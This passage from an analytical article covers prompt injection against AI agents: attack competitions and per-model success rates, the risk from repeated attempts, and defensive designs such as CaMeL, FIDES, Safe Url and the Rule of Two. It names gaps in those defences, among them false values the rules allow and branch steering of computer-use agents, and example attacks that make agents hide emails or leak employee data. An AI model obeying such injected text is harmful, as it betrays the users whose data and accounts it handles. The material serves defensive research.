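The attackers may have had an unrealistic advantage, because they had plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, could see how suspicious each attempt looked. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets no such feedback, but they can often practise on a copy, since some of these detectors are free to download and anyone can open an account with a commercial assistant. The attack on MELON also worked 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence.

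People did even better than software. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, and each challenge was beaten by at least one of them. In a direct comparison on a subset of the challenges, the automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. A challenge counted as broken by the group if any one of its hundreds of members broke it.

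Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to add and stop careless attackers. They are more sceptical about training on a fixed set of attacks. Research on image classifiers had found that such training fails against new attacks, and that lasting gains come only from generating new attacks against the model during training. IH-Challenge, which Nasr also worked on, used this method five months later. It made the model more resistant to determined human attackers, but they could still succeed on 11.7% of the tasks.

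### A public competition and the effect of repeated attempts

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition to test indirect prompt injection, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time. The participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

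An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all of them. The researchers took 44 attacks that had worked on Opus and tried them on other models, where they succeeded 44–81% of the time, so an attacker who can break the strongest model has a good chance of breaking the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus.

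These percentages are hard to translate into everyday risk. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers seldom have that information. But the rates also include clumsy first attempts, and an attacker with a good method would succeed more often.

A low rate per attempt also gives little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 1.0%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

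1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

After 69 attempts, the attacker has an even chance of having succeeded at least once. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 10%, a developer would have to reduce the success rate to about 0.1% per attempt.

Real attempts aren't independent, and this usually helps the defender. In a different Gray Swan test with stronger attacks, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If half of all scenarios were impossible to break and each attempt on the other half had a 2% chance, the average success rate per attempt would still be 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts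 would succeed in only about 43% of scenarios.

For the same reason, an attacker who finds a weak scenario can expect to succeed there again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked once on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model.

### Scores that developers published in 2026

By the summer of 2026, scores on Gray Swan's test had improved greatly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, gave results for several companies' models when the attacker had up to 15 attempts. The table combines the figures in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) with one for Opus 4.8 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

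| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than a set of 15 attempts did against Opus 5. The differences are large, but Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its own models did best. After the public competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models to help make them more robust. If a later test contains similar attacks, a good score may partly reflect training on them.

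Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.3%. Attackers don't choose at random, so the real rate could be higher.

An agent's vulnerability can depend as much on the kind of work it does as on the model. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. OpenAI likewise found that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat and failed more often when they came through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s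 GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Buyers often can't make this comparison between companies. In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent work and for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI published a single score for one kind, based on known attacks, and Google published no results for Gemini.

A company that gives an assistant access to its mail also has little control over how many times an attacker can try. Someone who emails 1,000 employees gets up to 1,000 attempts in one afternoon. Identical emails to the same model would tend to succeed or fail together, but an attacker can vary them. Dziemian and colleagues therefore argue that training isn't enough and that developers also need designs, such as CaMeL, that limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

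## CaMeL and other designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

In March 2026, OpenAI described the restructuring email that got ChatGPT to send out an employee's details in half of its tests. OpenAI argued that systems can't always detect such deception and should also limit the harm it does. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, takes this idea further by keeping strangers' text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. When other researchers ran CaMeL's code on a standard test, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

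### The comparison with customer service

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie about a missing refund or threaten the employee. The employer sets rules for the employee but expects some customers to succeed anyway, so its software caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the same job would have and to build those for the agent.

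OpenAI's pairing of sources and sinks helps developers decide where to put such controls. In the email attack, the source was the inbox and the sink was the ability to send data to a third party. An assistant that can't read email is of little use to most office workers, so it is more practical to put a check just before data is sent out.

OpenAI's check for web addresses, called Safe Url, is meant to stop leaks like EchoLeak's, in which a web address carries private data to the attacker. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a separate program with no access to users' conversations scans the public web and records the addresses it finds. If the exact address that the agent tries to open is in this record, the agent can open it. Otherwise the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. A web address that ends with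 a new employee's home address is very unlikely to be in the record.

OpenAI considered approving whole websites instead, but many trusted sites redirect visitors to other sites. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings. Safe Url produces some warnings too, since ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to a site that has asked not to be catalogued, according to OpenAI's help pages.

The check covers only data hidden in an address, so a page that passes can still contain false claims or hostile instructions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's review, adds that small leaks remain possible and that some OpenAI developers might not know to use the check in a new feature. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it doesn't say how often Safe Url stops the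 rest.

### Whether the comparison with human scams misleads

OpenAI had already compared prompt injection to scams in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls that comparison misleading. People can learn to resist scams, which exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, but prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in models, which can't reliably tell their user's instructions from a stranger's. The Decoder argues that the comparison shifts responsibility from OpenAI to users, or suggests that people should accept agents that fall for scams.

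The Decoder is right about the cause. A bank clerk who believes a stranger's letter still knows it isn't a memo from the manager, whereas a model may treat the two alike. But the March post uses the comparison to argue for software limits, which don't require users to be more careful. A cap on refunds reduces the loss whether the attacker exploited sympathy or a technical flaw. The objection is stronger when the software leaves the decision to the user, as Safe Url sometimes does, because the user may then have to judge the same plausible email that fooled the model.

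### How CaMeL divides the work

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, a first that has tools but never reads outside text and a second that reads outside text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out a gap in this design when they introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes, the second model has to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the first model will send the document there.

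CaMeL closes this gap with a third component, an interpreter, which is ordinary software. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the process:

1. The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that sets out every step.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step needs information from an email or web page, the interpreter passes that text to the reading model, which can't call tools. The reading model returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address.
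3. The interpreter tags the value with its origin and with who may see it. Anything that the program derives from the value gets the same tags. The planning model never sees the value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

In the example with Bob, the address has a tag showing that it came from the notes. A rule might let the agent send mail only to addresses the user already trusts and require it to ask about any others. The wording of the attack doesn't affect this check, because the interpreter uses only the tags. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes such systems mathematically, works through a similar case in which the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label when the program uses it to send a message.

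The reading model does a simpler task than the planning model, so it can be smaller and might run on the user's own device. The company that supplies the planning model would then never receive the user's mail.

### The employee-data email inside CaMeL

In OpenAI's test, the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. CaMeL's planning model might turn a simple version of that request into three steps:

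1. Fetch today's emails.
2. Have the reading model summarise what they say about the process.
3. Show the summary to the user.

The hostile email reaches only the reading model, so the email can't add a fourth step that submits the employee's details to an outside service, whatever authority it claims. It can still corrupt the summary, for example by inserting a request for the user to submit the details personally. The summary could also contain an image address with private data in it, as in EchoLeak, so the rules have to cover what the assistant displays as well as what it sends.

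The user also asked ChatGPT to check every source that might help, so a fuller program might open each link in the emails. The reading model could then return a link with the employee's home address added. The tags would show that this link came partly from private mail, and a good rule would block it or require the user's approval. The attack can still succeed if the user approves the request, mistaking it for routine company business.

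### What happened on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, such as making a reservation or a payment, in a simulated office suite, Slack workspace, bank and travel service. To test security, researchers put hostile instructions in the text that the agent's tools return, and pair each task with several attacker goals.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a competing defence and tests CaMeL's published code, which the SecureClaw team adapted to run on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 31.0% of the user's tasks under attack and 29.9% without an attack. SecureClaw completed 56.6% and 60.8% respectively, though some attacks may have succeeded against it. The adaptation might have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks, and the testers had an interest in the result.

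An agent without a defence completes many more tasks than one protected by CaMeL. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary GPT-4o agent on the same kinds of task. The agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings, but 152 attacks succeeded. The two studies used different set-ups, so the difference in completion rates gives only a rough idea of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

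*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT, another design that restricts an agent's actions, on five models. In most combinations of design and model, fewer than 3% of attacks succeeded, while the agents completed about a quarter to two thirds of the ordinary tasks.

Adaptive attacks broke 12 other defences, so a perfect score on known attacks is normally weak evidence of security. It is stronger evidence for CaMeL because persuasive wording can't change a program that the planning model has already written. An adaptive attacker would instead look for harmful values that the rules allow.

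### False values, bad rules and tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Suppose the employee asks for the Berlin hotel limit and the reading model finds the forged figure of 400 euros. The program takes a number at that point, so CaMeL passes the figure on. Tags can show that it came from the staff wiki, but not that it is false. A system that compares sources, such as Cordon-MAS, suits this problem better.

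CaMeL's protection also depends on its rules. If the rules let the agent email anyone in the user's contacts, a dishonest supplier among them can receive confidential files. If they allow only colleagues, the user has to approve every message to a customer. Someone must also update the rules when staff, tools or suppliers change. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has enough trouble with such policies himself and is nervous about asking ordinary users to write them.

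Software can write some of the rules by observing normal use. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's tool calls during a trial period and works out which inputs and sequences to allow. For example, it might allow any email address at the company's domain instead of listing each colleague. This saves work, but it assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the trial, and it may block legitimate actions that nobody needed in that period.

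Some tasks don't fit CaMeL's method. If an employee tells the assistant to deal with the requests in the inbox, the planning model can't write the full program without knowing what the requests say. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. It did in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. An assistant that carried out whatever it found in the inbox would be open to the attacks that CaMeL prevents, so developers can't fully remove this limit without giving up some protection.

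### What each design forbids

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs for agents with narrower jobs. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guideline for deciding which abilities to combine in an agent. FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, tracks data with labels much as CaMeL does. The table lists CaMeL under the design pattern it follows.

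| Design | What it forbids | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't read the results of its actions | It picks the wrong action from a fixed list |
| Plan then execute | Text that the agent reads can't add or change steps | The text alters what a step contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document can't use tools or affect the reading of others | It misjudges that document |
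| Dual LLM | The model with tools can't read outside text | The other model returns a false value, such as the attacker's address |
| Code then execute, with rules (CaMeL) | Outside text can't change the program, and no step may break a rule | A false value passes because the rules allow it |
| Context minimisation | The user's wording can't influence the final reply | It influences an earlier step, such as a database search |
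| Rule of Two | An agent can't combine untrusted text, private data and outside effects in one session without supervision | An attacker misuses two of the three |
| FIDES | Untrusted text can't lead to a consequential action, and data can't go to people not entitled to it | A permitted message contains false content |

The action selector suits a furniture shop's chatbot that only has to find an order or open the password page, but it can't handle a reasonable request the developers didn't foresee. Context minimisation could help the car dealer whose chatbot offered a car for a dollar. The software turns the customer's message into a search for current offers, then deletes the message before the model writes its reply, so a demand for a huge discount is gone before the model quotes a price.

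In the map-reduce design, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers a narrow question, such as whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it can't make the agent search for other files and send them out. RobustRAG separates passages for the same reason.

Most of these designs assume that the user's request is safe. If a user pastes a hostile email into the chat, they would treat the email as part of that trusted request, and CaMeL's planning model would read it.

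Meta's rule extends Willison's "lethal trifecta" to cover any change the agent makes, such as a booking, as well as sending data out. The company assistant has all three properties because it opens hotels' web pages, reads the employee's mail and makes bookings. The company could let it keep reading the pages and the mail but require approval for each booking, as Meta does in its own example of a travel assistant.

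The combination can also change during a session. The assistant could start by browsing without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files.

A developer can apply the Rule of Two without writing a program that tracks data, but the rule is less precise. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can post publicly can still spread an attacker's falsehoods, even if it has no private data to leak. Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation or spam, and that a user can defeat the purpose of supervision by blindly accepting a warning.

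### How FIDES uses labels

FIDES lets the planning model choose one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns text from an untrusted source, the software hides the text and gives the model only a name for it. The model can pass this name to another tool without reading the text.

Each piece of data has a label showing whether it is trusted and who may read it. If the software combines two pieces, it trusts the result only if it trusted both, and the permitted readers are the people allowed to read both:

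S = S₁ ∩ S₂

The agent may send the result to a group of people R only if every one of them is a permitted reader:

R ⊆ S

Suppose the employee and the HR department may read an HR email, while the employee and an outside sender may read the restructuring email. Only the employee may read a summary of both, so FIDES wouldn't send it to the outside service or to HR, even though the employee might want HR to have it.

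FIDES can also handle some tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting proposed by email, a separate model reads each email and answers only yes or no to the question of whether it proposes a meeting. The planning model uses this answer to decide whether to create an entry. An attacker can still cause an unwanted entry, but can't send the planning model a new instruction through a yes-or-no answer.

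Costa and colleagues compared three GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo, with and without the rules on actions and data. The table shows the number of successful attacks and, for runs without an attack, the simple average of the completion rates in the four settings.

| Agent | Attacks, no rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Attacks, with rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% | 0 | 41.9% |
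| Agent that hides every tool result | 0 | 46.5% | 0 | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 60.6% | 0 | 50.0% |

The rules stopped the attacks on all three agents, but they halved the ordinary agent's usefulness. FIDES recovered part of the loss. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same rules, so some of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty working with hidden data.

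The zeros depend on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with its rules on, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after checking them by hand. Across the agents they tested, the excluded results included blocked actions, actions the rules allowed, and attacks that changed only a text. A user who received the altered text might still consider that an attack. The researchers also labelled data as untrusted wherever AgentDojo places its attacks, whereas a company has to predict where hostile text will appear.

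### Usefulness, cost and deployment

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write programs in advance that covered many possible screens. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a set of realistic computer tasks. The researchers counted a task as solved if any of several attempts worked, so someone who runs the agent once should expect worse results.

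An attacker can still steer such an agent between the branches already in its program. For example, if the program includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement can imitate a notice so that the agent's click opens the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". CaMeL's rules help little here because a click can do different things, such as closing a notice or deleting a file. A second model can check what the first one reports about the screen, but the researchers also built attacks designed to get past such checks.

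*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) measured the cost of COBRA, a similar design with two models. Standard planning cost an average of $0.33 per task, and a more elaborate method cost $0.59. The interpreter added no model costs. In one arrangement, a small model on the researchers' own machines handled 78% of the tokens, and they paid an outside supplier only for planning. This can lower a company's bills, but it then has to pay for its own hardware.

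Delay may matter more to someone waiting for an answer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that the reading model can take more than ten seconds to process ten emails. In the paper's internal tests, reusing programs for common requests and extracting data from standard forms with ordinary software cut delay and token use by up to half.

Companies also use groups of agents that pass work to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such groups. Protecting each agent separately made the groups substantially less useful, and protecting the communication between agents generally caused a smaller additional loss. A company that has already accepted the first loss may therefore find it worthwhile to protect the communication too.

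The CaMeL systems in these tests are research prototypes, whereas OpenAI already uses Safe Url in ChatGPT. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that CaMeL's guarantees don't depend on a model spotting an attack. It also says that fixed controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness, and recommends adding classifiers that look for attacks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to check who an agent is acting for and whether its task stays within permitted bounds, because a valid login doesn't establish either.

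One proposal in the Forum's brief is to give an agent each permission only for the task that needs it and withdraw the permission afterwards. The travel assistant could then make bookings only while handling a booking request, so a hostile web page it opened at another time couldn't make it book anything. This works less well for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every morning. The user would have to grant the permission again each day or leave it in place while the agent reads strangers' mail daily.
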